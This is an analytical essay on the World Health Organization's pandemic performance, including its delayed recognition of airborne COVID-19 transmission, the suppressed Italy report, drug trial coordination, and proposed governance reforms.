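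Aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, much as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. The droplet and airborne theories therefore both predict that most infections will happen at close range. WHO experts nevertheless treated close-range infection as evidence for droplets, as Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos pointed out in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (2021).

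### From "airborne" to "not airborne" and back

Tedros told a press conference on 11 February 2020 that the new coronavirus was airborne. A little later he apologised for using "the military word" and said he had meant that it spread through droplets. When WHO staff advise on biological weapons, they class an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until they have firm evidence that it is not. In its advice to the public, the WHO made the opposite assumption. On 28 February it released a video saying that droplets were too heavy to travel more than about a metre. On 28 March it tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and described claims to the contrary as misinformation.

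On 7 February Junji Cao, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had told Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, that the authorities might be overlooking airborne spread. According to *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* (2023), by Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, she gathered 36 experts after the tweet and emailed a petition addressed to Tedros on 1 April. A WHO official phoned her within an hour. Two days later the whole group joined a conference call, in which they felt that WHO staff and the experts the WHO had invited were trying to dismiss the petition. On 16 April the WHO replied that airborne transmission was "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly happened during certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe.

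The petitioners had agreed not to talk to journalists at first. Some were doctors who worked for governments and could not join a media campaign, so the group decided to publish an open letter in a scientific journal. Two leading journals rejected it, on 28 May and 17 June. A third published it on 6 July, with the support of more than 200 scientists, and newspapers around the world reported it. The next day Benedetta Allegranzi, who led the WHO's work on infection control, said that the evidence was emerging but "not definitive", and that the WHO could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, closed and poorly ventilated places (KPBS, 2020).

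The WHO published a new scientific brief on 9 July, after three days of publicity for the petitioners' letter. Three months of private correspondence had achieved less, but the letter may not deserve all the credit. Van Kerkhove told reporters that the WHO had been in "active engagement" with the group since April and was already preparing the brief, according to UN News' *WHO to issue new brief on airborne transmission* (2020).

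The later changes came in small steps.

| Date | What the WHO did |
|---|---|
| 9 July 2020 | Accepted that airborne spread in crowded indoor spaces was possible, but said nobody had demonstrated it |
| 13 October 2020 | Advised the public to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact |
| November 2020 | Promoted ventilation without explaining why its advice had changed |
| 1 March 2021 | Published detailed guidance on ventilation, without linking it directly to airborne transmission |
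| 30 April 2021 | Stated on its website that aerosols can infect people in crowded or badly ventilated rooms, but did not use the word "airborne" |
| 23 December 2021 | Described both short-range and long-range airborne transmission on its website |

The WHO took 103 days to correct its claim that COVID-19 was not airborne if the July 2020 brief counts as a reversal, 398 days if only the April 2021 text counts, and 635 days if the correction had to use the word "airborne".

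Specialists noticed the mistake early and reported it to the right people, so the WHO lost most of this time in deciding on a correction and publishing it, two delays that partly overlapped. Around the time of the April 2021 change, a senior WHO official told a journalist that the organisation was promoting ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but that its staff avoided the word "airborne". Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) quote the interview in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. They found that the WHO had not highlighted its changes of position in press conferences or major campaigns, and wrote that as late as March 2022 the word was almost completely absent from its public statements outside that one web page.

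In November 2022 Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, said the organisation should have called the virus airborne "much earlier, based on the available evidence". The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error* (2022) also reported her partial defence that the WHO had recommended ventilation and masks all along.

In April 2024 the WHO (2024) tried to end the confusion over words by announcing the first internationally agreed terms for how germs spread through the air. Four public health agencies, including the American and European ones, had endorsed the terms. The WHO dropped the 5-micrometre boundary and called particles of every size "infectious respiratory particles".

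### Was the evidence too uncertain?

The WHO set out the reasons for its March 2020 position in a scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). An analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported any airborne transmission. Researchers who sampled the air in some patients' rooms had found no trace of the virus. Another experiment had shown that the virus could survive for three hours in aerosols, but it used a powerful machine that did not mimic a cough. Finding the virus's genetic material in air samples did not prove that the virus could still infect anyone.

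The evidence from China against airborne transmission was weaker than it looked. Investigators could record that somebody had been close to a patient, but could not see which particles had infected them, so they would probably have reported no airborne transmission even if it was happening. There was also some evidence for airborne transmission, though it was not conclusive. Randall and colleagues cite reports that far fewer health workers caught the virus once hospitals in Wuhan introduced full airborne precautions, and that researchers had found its genetic material on air vents in hospital rooms.

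An organisation that is uncertain should say so. In the brief, the WHO's staff called for further studies and noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart already advised airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients. They left all of this doubt out of the tweet, which would have been overconfident even if the virus had turned out not to be airborne.

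As in the dispute over masks, the question was how much proof a low-risk precaution needs. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, argue that health scientists usually try harder to avoid endorsing measures that do not work than to avoid rejecting measures that do. That caution makes sense for a new drug, which may harm the patient, but much less sense for opening a window. Even an expert who saw only a one-in-five chance in April 2020 that aerosols mattered would have been sensible to advise people to meet outdoors and air their rooms.

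Critics of this precautionary approach argue that every action has risks, so caution about one danger can increase another. This objection partly applies to respirators, because if every hospital had given them to all its staff while supplies were short, the doctors and nurses most exposed to aerosols might have gone without. It hardly applies to ventilation, which the WHO did not promote to the public until November.

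By July 2020 the WHO knew of outbreaks at a choir practice, in restaurants and in fitness classes that suggested airborne spread. Its staff said that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain them. That was reasonable for any single outbreak, but became less convincing as similar cases accumulated, almost always indoors. The mistake had probably become entrenched by the end of 2020, and Swaminathan's statement suggests that this happened sooner.

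### A doctrine older than the WHO

Jimenez and colleagues attribute the delay to a belief, taught to doctors for more than a century, that diseases rarely spread through the air. Until the late nineteenth century, most European physicians thought that foul air, or miasma, caused epidemics. When the London doctor John Snow argued in 1854 that cholera spread through water, the Board of Health rejected his conclusion. Sanitary reformers had built sewers that emptied into the Thames, a source of the city's drinking water, so accepting Snow's theory would have meant admitting that they had helped to spread the disease.

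After scientists showed that germs cause disease, the medical establishment became too dismissive of airborne spread. Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued in a 1910 book that people caught infections almost entirely by close contact. He thought worrying about the air would distract them from cleanliness. Health officials also claimed that the German bacteriologist Carl Flügge had shown that large droplets spread tuberculosis at short range. But Flügge had used the word "droplets" for particles of every size. His team waited up to five hours for particles to settle, and he recommended ventilation as well as distance.

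In the 1930s the American researchers William and Mildred Wells showed that small droplets dry out before they reach the ground, leaving particles that can float for a long time. Many health officials dismissed the finding as a return to miasma. Researchers did not publish proof that tuberculosis is airborne until 1962, after guinea pigs caught it from the air of a hospital ward. Alexander Langmuir, who had long led epidemiology at the CDC, admitted in the 1980s that Wells had been right about measles too. Even then, most doctors accepted a disease as airborne only if people caught it without being in the same room as a patient.

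This history explains why capable experts misread the evidence. They had learned that nearly all respiratory infections spread by droplets, so they expected much stronger proof that a new one was airborne. Someone who thinks the chance of airborne spread is 1% will raise it only to about 9% after seeing evidence that is ten times more probable if the disease is airborne than if it is not. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99. Someone who starts at 50% would move to 91% on the same evidence.

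Jimenez and colleagues were not neutral historians, since 13 of the 23 also helped to write the petitioners' account of their dispute with the WHO. But Langmuir's admission and the tuberculosis experiment do not depend on their interpretation. A larger weakness is that the doctrine explains why the WHO was slow to decide, but not why staff who recommended ventilation because the virus could be airborne still avoided saying so.

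### Who sat on the committee

Until early 2021 the WHO relied mainly on one group of outside experts for its advice on preventing infection. Greenhalgh and colleagues reported that most of them were hospital doctors trained in infectious diseases, and that they gave far more weight to randomised trials than to laboratory studies or investigations of single outbreaks. It is hard to run a randomised trial of how a virus moves through a room, so this standard discounted most of what aerosol scientists knew. Neither the WHO's regularly updated guideline nor a review of airborne transmission that it commissioned had an aerosol scientist among its authors.

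Members of the group were openly dismissive of the petitioners. One told Live Science that most of them were chemists, engineers and owners of ventilation companies, without a broad understanding of how diseases spread. The WHO official who ran the group's secretariat asked in *Nature* why these theories came mainly from engineers when most clinicians and epidemiologists disagreed. Greenhalgh and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, argued that such experts had built their status on the droplet theory and its methods, and so had a stake in defending both.

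The study's method cannot prove this. The researchers chose a small set of public documents because they would help to build the cases, and interviewed nobody. They picked three disputes in the UK and Canada partly because they already knew them, and later added Japan as a contrast. They acknowledged that they had argued elsewhere that the virus was airborne. A reviewer objected that infection specialists honestly believed their knowledge was better and were not protecting their status. Greenhalgh and colleagues replied that an honest scientist whose reputation rests on a theory will be slower to doubt it. This is plausible, but it makes the two explanations almost impossible to tell apart using public documents.

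The argument about membership is stronger than the argument about motives because, whatever their reasons, the people who judged the petition shared the belief it challenged. The WHO later consulted the petitioners on ventilation, and at least two of them sat on a separate panel on engineering controls. However, adding one or two aerosol scientists to the main group might not have been enough, since two journals outside the WHO's control had also rejected the open letter, and one reviewer thought the evidence for airborne spread was very weak.

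### Not enough respirators

If the WHO had called the virus airborne, health workers everywhere could have demanded respirators that hospitals did not have. Improving ventilation in schools, offices and hospitals would also have cost governments a lot. Greenhalgh and colleagues thought the respirator shortage had played a part, and that the droplet theory made the shortage seem less urgent.

But the WHO could have rationed respirators without denying airborne spread. The CDC and its European counterpart recommended respirators for carers and accepted ordinary medical masks when supplies ran short. The shortage also eased long before the advice changed. On 8 June 2020 Quebec's director of public health banned health workers from wearing N95 respirators except for a few procedures. The nurses' union challenged the ban at a labour tribunal, arguing that there was no shortage, and the province's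 health minister later confirmed that there were enough respirators.

The judge ruled for the nurses in March 2021 and criticised the public health institute's expert for "fallacies" in his evidence. More than a hundred health professionals, most of them doctors and nurses with a background in infectious diseases, then signed a public letter against the ruling. They warned that wearing respirators for long periods caused headaches, skin damage and fatigue. Supplies were plentiful by then, so the letter suggests that many specialists really believed the droplet theory and were not just trying to conserve respirators.

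### Sandman's five reasons

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, gave five reasons for the delay in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long* (2022). The WHO sees its job as certifying what most experts believe, so it follows changes in science instead of leading them. Like many health agencies, it struggles to admit uncertainty and is reluctant to say it has changed its mind. After the 2009 influenza pandemic proved mild, it was afraid of seeming alarmist again. It also shapes its messages to encourage the behaviour it wants, in this case calm precaution.

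Sandman inferred these motives from outside, and the evidence for them varies. The fear of seeming alarmist fits January 2020 better than late March, when the WHO had declared a pandemic and was urging governments to do more. The WHO may still have worried that people would panic at the idea of a deadly airborne virus, but Sandman cited no document showing this.

He had better evidence that the WHO dislikes admitting mistakes. In 2005 it hired his wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, to draft guidelines on communicating during outbreaks. Member states adopted five of her six guidelines and left out the one on acknowledging and apologising for mistakes. In 2021, WHO staff replaced the text of a web page without marking what was new. The droplet doctrine doesn't explain why the WHO was slow to publish, but its dislike of admitting mistakes does.

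Sandman thought certifying consensus was arguably the right job for the WHO, because a body that promoted every minority theory would often be wrong. But other experts treat the WHO's position as evidence of the consensus. On 1 April 2020 a journal editor turned down a warning by Morawska and Cao, partly because the editor believed the authorities already acknowledged long-distance airborne spread. The WHO had denied it four days earlier. In June a reviewer rejected the open letter, partly because cases were falling in countries that followed the limited measures "currently advised by the WHO". If the WHO waits for journals and their reviewers rely on the WHO, a shared mistake can last even though everyone is willing to follow the consensus.

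### The CDC and Japan

The CDC is an American government agency that employs thousands of its own scientists and does not need the WHO's approval. Yet it changed its public position at almost the same pace. In March 2020 it said that the virus spread mainly through droplets, although it added that people might inhale them. In September it posted a statement accepting airborne transmission, then took it down three days later, saying that staff had published a draft by mistake. In October it accepted that airborne transmission sometimes happened, but said in a scientific brief that most infections came from close contact. On 7 May 2021, one week after the WHO, the CDC acknowledged that inhaling aerosols was an important way to catch the virus.

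Japan acted much earlier, because its officials investigated outbreaks differently. Contact tracers in most countries asked whom a patient might have infected, while Japanese tracers also asked where the patient had been infected. Tracing backwards helps when a few people cause most of the infections. If one patient in ten causes 80% of infections, a random patient has a 10% chance of being one of these spreaders, but the person who infected that patient has an 80% chance. Local health officers in Japan already did this kind of tracing for tuberculosis, which they knew to be airborne.

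The clusters found in Japan had three things in common: closed spaces, crowds and close-range conversation. On 9 March 2020 the Japanese government asked people to avoid such places "even before scientific evidence for clear standards is found". Officials gave useful advice without announcing that the virus was airborne or first settling whether it was. Hitoshi Oshitani, the virologist behind the policy, had spent years as a WHO adviser and worked on the clusters with a mathematician. The WHO adopted the advice seven months after Japan issued it.

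Japan's advice on closed spaces shows that a government could reach the right advice with evidence available in early March. Japan had far fewer deaths than most Western countries, but more than some of its neighbours. How many lives the advice saved is unclear, because Japan also had strict border controls and widespread mask-wearing.

Centralisation at the WHO was probably not the main cause of the delay, because many separate health bodies were also slow to correct the mistake. *Preventing Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Hospitals and Nursing Homes* (2020) notes that the Canadian, Belgian and Swiss governments had acknowledged airborne spread by November 2020. But the CDC still treated it as an occasional exception, and British infection-control officials and the health authorities of Quebec and British Columbia had not accepted it. Experts in these organisations had learned the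 same doctrine as those at the WHO, so on this question the organisations were not independent checks on the WHO or on each other.

Not all the health agencies that made the same mistake had copied the WHO. British Columbia's disease control centre tweeted on 11 February 2020 that the virus was not airborne, more than six weeks before the WHO did. The doctrine they shared was probably the main cause of the mistake, and the WHO's firm endorsement then made it harder to challenge.

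The people who challenged the droplet theory were aerosol physicists, Japanese tuberculosis officers, a nurses' union and a judge, all from outside the field. British officials mostly waited for the WHO. They included the droplet theory in the first version of their evidence review and had repeated it in eleven more versions by the spring of 2021. But on 5 March 2021, Public Health England published guidance on ventilation, citing the guidance the WHO had published four days earlier.

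## Was the WHO too powerful or too weak?

The WHO could not order any country to follow its advice on masks or airborne transmission, but its endorsement made its mistakes on both harder to challenge. Some critics conclude that the organisation has too much influence and too few people able to restrain it, while others conclude that governments left it too weak to find out what was happening in their countries or to report it publicly.

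### The case that it has too much authority

Some of the best evidence in Dingwall's article for Social Science Space predates COVID-19. During the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013, the WHO and other international organisations tried to impose their methods on villages, sometimes by seizing the bodies of the dead. This failed. Transmission fell when health workers negotiated with families over other ways to transfer the spiritual powers the families associated with the corpses. Anthropologists had urged this from the start, but, like aerosol physicists in 2020, they were outside the WHO's usual circle of advisers. Dingwall blames a narrow biomedical outlook, which he traces partly to the WHO's dependence on donations from companies and foundations.

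He feared that the draft amendments to the IHR would make this much worse. On his reading, they would have let the Director-General declare an emergency over a merely potential threat, then close borders, require vaccination and censor critics. He thought they could also have forced Sweden, whose public health experts chose milder restrictions than most of Europe, to conform. In his view, a system should be safe even when the person running it is not exceptionally virtuous.

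Governments dropped the parts that worried him most. The drafts had come from member states, not the WHO's staff. Early in 2023, a committee of outside experts advised governments to keep the existing reference to human rights. The text they adopted in June 2024 keeps that reference and still defines the WHO's recommendations as non-binding.

The rest of his complaint still holds, because it is about the WHO's accountability rather than its power to give orders. A government can ignore the WHO's advice, but nobody can appeal against it. WHO staff are immune from many kinds of legal proceedings, and journalists cannot use freedom of information laws to obtain the organisation's documents.

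### The case that governments kept it weak

The Independent Panel argued the opposite in its interim report of January 2021. Its co-chair, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, said governments looked to the WHO for leadership but had kept it "underpowered and under-resourced". When a new disease is suspected, she said, "all WHO can do is ask and hope to be invited in", as Health Policy Watch reported in *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

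The delay in publishing the virus's genome was one consequence of this weakness. Three Chinese government laboratories had decoded it by 5 January 2020, according to the Associated Press in *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020). But on 3 January the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. In Bangkok, scientists examining a sick traveller from Wuhan had worked out part of a coronavirus genome by 9 January, but could not confirm that it was the virus spreading in Wuhan because they had no published genome to compare it with. On 11 January a team in Shanghai published the genome without waiting for the government laboratories, and the Thai sequence matched it completely. The authorities temporarily closed the Shanghai laboratory on 12 January.

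In public, the WHO thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately". Recordings of internal meetings suggest that its officials praised China in the hope of getting more information. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, told colleagues that it was time to press China harder, and that the WHO should make its own analysis of whether the virus spread easily between people. The WHO could not do that analysis without China's data. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought that a confrontation might have ended China's cooperation.

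Weak legal powers do not fully explain the WHO's praise of China. As Ryan reminded his colleagues, the WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania only four months earlier for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak. It had the same powers over both countries. In 2003, before the present IHR existed, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland openly criticised China for hiding the SARS outbreak, and the WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong. The WHO's leaders could have been blunter in 2020. They judged that the consequences would be too serious, and they may have been right, but Tanzania's treatment suggests that the consequences depended on which country was withholding the information.

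Dingwall and the panel disagree less than they seem to. He objects to a power to compel, such as the power to close another country's borders. The panel mainly wanted a power to investigate and publish the findings. An organisation could have that power without the power to compel, as accident investigators do.

### The report on Italy

On 13 May 2020 the WHO's European office published *An Unprecedented Challenge*, a 102-page account of how Italy, the first Western country with a large outbreak, had coped. It was meant to help countries that the epidemic would reach later. The office withdrew it the next day and never republished it. Francesco Zambon, an official in Venice, had coordinated the work, and Wim Van Lerberghe was the lead author.

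Though not especially hostile to Italy's government, the report noted that Italy had not updated its influenza pandemic plan since 2006, and it called the hospitals' first reaction "improvised, chaotic and creative". The first point embarrassed Ranieri Guerra, an Assistant Director-General of the WHO, who had run the prevention department of Italy's health ministry from 2014 to 2017. In March 2020 the WHO had sent him back to Rome to work with the ministry. Two days before publication he told Zambon to write that the ministry had updated the plan in 2016. Zambon refused, because the 2016 text was identical to the old one. Zambon later said Guerra had threatened him with dismissal. Guerra denies interfering, and told the *Financial Times* the plan had not needed an update.

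Other emails show how much Italy's goodwill mattered to the WHO's managers. On 13 May Guerra reminded Zambon that Italy had just given the WHO €10 million and was about to negotiate the funding of the Venice office. On 15 May Hans Kluge, the European regional director, wrote that the Italian health minister, Roberto Speranza, was "very disappointed" and added, "We need MoH [ministry of health] happy and sign off for Venice", according to emails seen by the Associated Press. The donation was worth about 0.2% of the WHO's two-year budget of $5.8 billion, so officials evidently can worry about offending a government even when it is not a major funder.

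Italy may not have caused the withdrawal, though. The report contained a box of about 300 words on the first weeks of the outbreak in China, and the WHO's own office in China demanded its removal. Health Policy Watch, in *‘China Box’* (2020), described an internal email asking colleagues to withdraw the document at once and treat the matter as an emergency. The box's one real mistake was to imply that China had reported the cluster to the WHO on 31 December 2019. In fact, WHO staff had found a press release from Wuhan. The box also referred to signs of human-to-human transmission in mid-January that were hard to reconcile with the WHO's statements at the time. Brussels Signal's *WHO ‘withdrew critical Covid report at request of China and Italian government’* (2025) blames Beijing in its headline, but the messages it quotes came from the WHO's staff in China, who complained that the box contradicted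 the WHO's official timeline.

The authors deleted the box within hours and had new copies printed. In December 2020 the WHO confirmed that it had taken the report down because of the box, and said that its European office had kept the report offline for unrelated reasons. It said that a new procedure for reviewing national responses had replaced such reports, but it published that procedure only on 23 July, ten weeks after taking the report down.

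Italy's displeasure better explains why the WHO did not republish the report. Kluge proposed letting ministry officials take part in a review. *WHO official spiked Italy report to avoid angering Rome* (Manila Bulletin, 2021) reports that prosecutors in Bergamo, one of the worst-hit provinces, quoted messages in which Guerra said he had agreed with Speranza to rewrite the report jointly. Speranza denied applying any pressure, and the WHO says Italy never asked it to remove anything. In January 2021 Kluge also denied any pressure, but said his office should have shown the ministry the text first to catch factual mistakes (infonews.ca, *WHO blames spiked Italy report on error, “overlooked” rule*). Zambon replied that he had given Guerra a detailed outline for the ministry a month before publication, and that the report was always supposed to be independent.

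So dependence on a member state probably kept the report off the website, but the WHO's managers also used their own power over what staff could publish. Zambon could turn to nobody above them except Tedros. He wrote to Tedros on 28 May, warning of "catastrophic" damage to the WHO's independence. He filed an ethics complaint, failed to get whistleblower protection, and resigned, effective 31 March 2021. When Bergamo's prosecutors wanted to question the authors, the WHO at first invoked its staff's legal immunity.

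The WHO's internal appeals board thought Zambon was probably entitled to whistleblower protection. But in February 2025 the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, dismissed his claim of retaliation, partly because it thought he had a personal interest in the report. It awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs because the WHO had failed to distance itself from Guerra's public remarks about him. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* argued that the ruling would discourage others from speaking up. It also said that the tribunal's judgments are almost impossible to reopen, since only one of more than 160 applications for review had succeeded.

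The attempt to suppress the report failed. Zambon's team had already sent it to 15,000 contacts, and the Italian television programme *Report* broadcast Guerra's emails. Dentico and Fletcher (2020) published Zambon's warning to Kluge in *World Health Organization's Censorship Of Report On Italy's Pandemic Response*. The WHO had no authority over journalists and prosecutors, so they could pursue the matter in ways its staff could not.

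### Did many separate governments do better?

Governments were free to act on their own judgement, but in March 2020 most did not. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu and colleagues, 2020) examines when the rich countries of the OECD introduced measures such as closing schools and banning public events. These countries had very different populations, hospitals and numbers of cases, but most adopted the same measures within about two weeks. What nearby countries had already done strongly influenced governments' decisions. Stronger democracies acted later and were more influenced by other countries' choices.

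Copying can be sensible for each government and still bad for all of them together. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this problem in 1992 as an informational cascade. Suppose each government's own evidence points to the right policy 70% of the time, and governments decide in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. If the first two choose the same policy, the third should copy them even when its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every government after it is in the same position, so no later evidence affects the choice of policy.

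The first two governments are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they differ, and the process starts again with the next pair. Everyone therefore ends up copying the wrong policy 9/58 of the time, or about 16%. That is better than the 30% risk of a single government deciding alone. But if 37 governments decided independently, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

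Copying can still be the right choice in an emergency, and Britain would have done better to copy Italy sooner. Britain's official public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in November 2025 that the country's response had been "too little, too late". It cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The drawback of copying comes later, when governments want to know which measures worked and have few countries that acted differently to compare themselves with. Sweden provided a useful comparison. Its own commission concluded in 2022 that avoiding a general lockdown had been right, but that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020.

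The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found a similar problem among one government's advisers. Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only strategy dated from 2011 and assumed influenza, and hardly anyone asked whether a different virus might need a different response. Advisers did not have enough freedom to dissent, outsiders seldom challenged them, and the inquiry said that "groupthink" often undermined their advice. Guerra defended the Italian plan by saying that it covered only influenza, so two governments with separate experts had the same gap. International rankings did not reflect this gap either. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States and Britain first and second in the world for preparedness. Helen Clark, the panel's other co-chair, said that such measures had not predicted how well countries would control the virus.

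The inquiry recommended both more centralisation and more dissent. It wanted one independent statutory body to advise on preparedness for the whole United Kingdom, and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the government's plans before anyone relied on them.

Separate authorities did better when each had its own data to examine. In March 2021 Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. On 17 March the WHO recommended that countries keep using it. German and Norwegian doctors worked out how the vaccine could cause the clots, and on 7 April the European Medicines Agency listed them as a very rare side effect. The WHO's advice was reasonable, since for most people the vaccine prevented far more deaths than it caused. But a country with few infections and other vaccines available could also have good reason to choose differently, and Denmark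 stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine. If one body had held all the data and decided for everyone, it might have found the clots as quickly, but only if its own staff had thought to look.

### One large trial and thousands of small ones

The best evidence for centralisation comes from drug trials. In January 2020 the WHO advised doctors not to give steroids routinely to COVID-19 patients outside trials. Steroids calm inflammation, which can damage the lungs, but they also weaken the body's defences against viruses. Doctors had argued about this for years, but argument alone could not settle it.

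The British RECOVERY trial showed in 89 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford designed it so that an exhausted hospital doctor could enrol a patient in minutes. A website assigned the treatment at random, and researchers followed most patients through National Health Service records. The country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients in the trial instead of giving them unproven drugs. The investigators announced the result on 16 June 2020.

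| Patients' breathing support | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, although the apparent harm could be due to chance. NHS England estimated in March 2021 that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and perhaps a million worldwide. The WHO changed its guideline on 2 September 2020, after pooling seven trials.

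Elsewhere most researchers ran smaller trials. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the American drug regulator reviewed nearly 2,900 trial arms (groups of patients receiving a particular treatment) in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021). Only about 5% were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. American hospitals treated huge numbers of COVID-19 patients, but no single organisation could enrol most of them in the same few trials.

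Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 25% to 22%. A trial needs about 4,200 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting this benefit. If 42 hospitals each run their own trial with 100 patients in each group, they use the same 8,400 patients, but each trial has only about a 7% chance of showing that the drug works. About three of the 42 would show a benefit. If the drug did nothing, about one still would by luck. Doctors reading these results could hardly tell the two situations apart. Researchers could combine the trials afterwards, but only if the hospitals had happened to test the same drug in similar ways.

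Having many independent checkers therefore corrects a mistake only when each of them can detect it. A nurse can notice a misprinted dosing chart, but nobody can tell from a single ward that a treatment causes three extra deaths per hundred patients.

The WHO's Solidarity trial applied the same idea across countries. It tested remdesivir, hydroxychloroquine, the HIV drug lopinavir, and interferon. The first results, in October 2020, covered 11,330 patients in 30 countries and found that none of the four treatments clearly reduced deaths. A week later the American regulator approved remdesivir anyway, relying largely on an American trial of 1,062 patients in which the typical patient given the drug recovered in 10 days instead of 15. In November the WHO advised against using remdesivir for hospital patients.

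Both authorities were partly right. The final results of the Solidarity trial, published in 2022, covered more patients. Among those on oxygen but not on a ventilator, 14.6% died with remdesivir, compared with 16.3% without it. Patients already on ventilators did not benefit. The WHO had run the trial that produced this evidence against its guideline, and its staff published the results. The WHO then reversed its advice for severe cases.

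RECOVERY collected evidence centrally, but its investigators were not the only people who could judge it. An independent committee monitored the data, the investigators published their methods, and doctors abroad could check the findings against other trials. But a single trial can test only the drugs its organisers choose. A separate international trial, REMAP-CAP, reported in January 2021 that the arthritis drug tocilizumab saved lives among the sickest patients, after several small trials had found no benefit. RECOVERY confirmed this a month later. The ideal number of large trials was probably more than one but far fewer than several thousand.

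### Which reforms add power, and which add checks

The panel's final report in May 2021 asked governments to let WHO investigators enter a country at short notice, and to let the WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's prior approval. These measures would give the WHO more power to check governments, but would not let it order anyone to close a school. The panel also proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General and the regional directors, and higher membership fees so that the WHO would rely less on voluntary donations.

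| Reform | What it would change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections | More WHO power to find things out, and a check on governments | Not adopted |
| Publishing without a government's approval | The same | Not adopted in the form the panel proposed |
| Higher membership fees | Less dependence on donors | Agreed in 2022, to reach half the core budget by 2030–31 |
| Single seven-year term | Less reason to please governments | Not adopted; the Director-General can serve two five-year terms |
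| Amended IHR | A new "pandemic emergency" alert and a committee of states to oversee implementation | In force since 19 September 2025, except in countries that rejected them |
| Pandemic Agreement | Duties on governments to prepare and to share vaccines and technology | Adopted in May 2025, not in force |

The United States and Italy were among the countries that rejected the IHR amendments. The amendments added an alert level above a PHEIC but none below it, even though the emergency committee had split in January 2020 partly because it had no lower option.

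Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement without a vote against it, and specified in it that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. They left the hardest part to an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Countries that share them would get faster access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. This could matter in a case like the withheld genome of January 2020. Governments had meant to finish the annex by May 2026, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now gives May 2027 as the target. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what a government must do when it detects such a pathogen and to whom the annex's advisory group should report. Countries cannot ratify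 the agreement until they have agreed on the annex.

Since 2021, governments have mostly refused to give the WHO the power to inspect them and have done little to strengthen the checks on the WHO itself. Limiting the Director-General to a single term would not solve the second problem. A Director-General who cannot be re-elected has less reason to flatter ministers but, on Popper's argument, also has less reason to listen to anyone. A single term makes sense only alongside other ways of contesting the WHO's decisions, such as an appeal body whose findings on whistleblowers bind the Director-General.

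The WHO's existing oversight body for emergencies is the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, set up after the West African Ebola epidemic. It reviews the WHO's emergency work and reports to governments, but it can only make recommendations, and the Director-General appoints its members. In May 2020 it largely defended the WHO's early response, noting that understanding is normally incomplete at the start of an outbreak of a new disease. That was a fair point about January 2020. A year later the Independent Panel, with its own staff and more time, found delays that the committee had not criticised.

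A shortage of money now limits what any reform can do. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* reports that the WHO is cutting its staff by a quarter in 2026. It also argues that the WHO's structure spreads responsibility too thinly, because regional offices answer both to their own governments and to the Director-General. The Italian affair fits this description. The China office demanded the removal, the European office carried it out, and when reporters asked Geneva about it in December 2020, officials there sent them back to the European office.

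### The contest for the next Director-General

Governments will elect Tedros's successor in May 2027. *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six Contenders Emerge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) listed Kluge, Hanan Balkhy, Hanan Al Kuwari, Budi Sadikin, María Neira and Gevorg Tamamyan. By 23 November, seven candidates had made their case to African health ministers (Cullinan, 2026, *What Can WHO Director-General Candidates Offer Africa?*).

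The election of the Director-General is more open than it used to be. Candidates answered questions at a public forum on 18 November, and the Geneva Learning Foundation published the transcript, *First Candidates’ Forum for the election of the WHO Director-General* (2026). But governments nominate the candidates and vote on them in a secret ballot. Diplomats told Farge, Le Poidevin and Widianto (2026) that China planned to put forward its own candidate after the United States left the organisation (*Exclusive-China plans late entry into WHO leadership race, sources say*).

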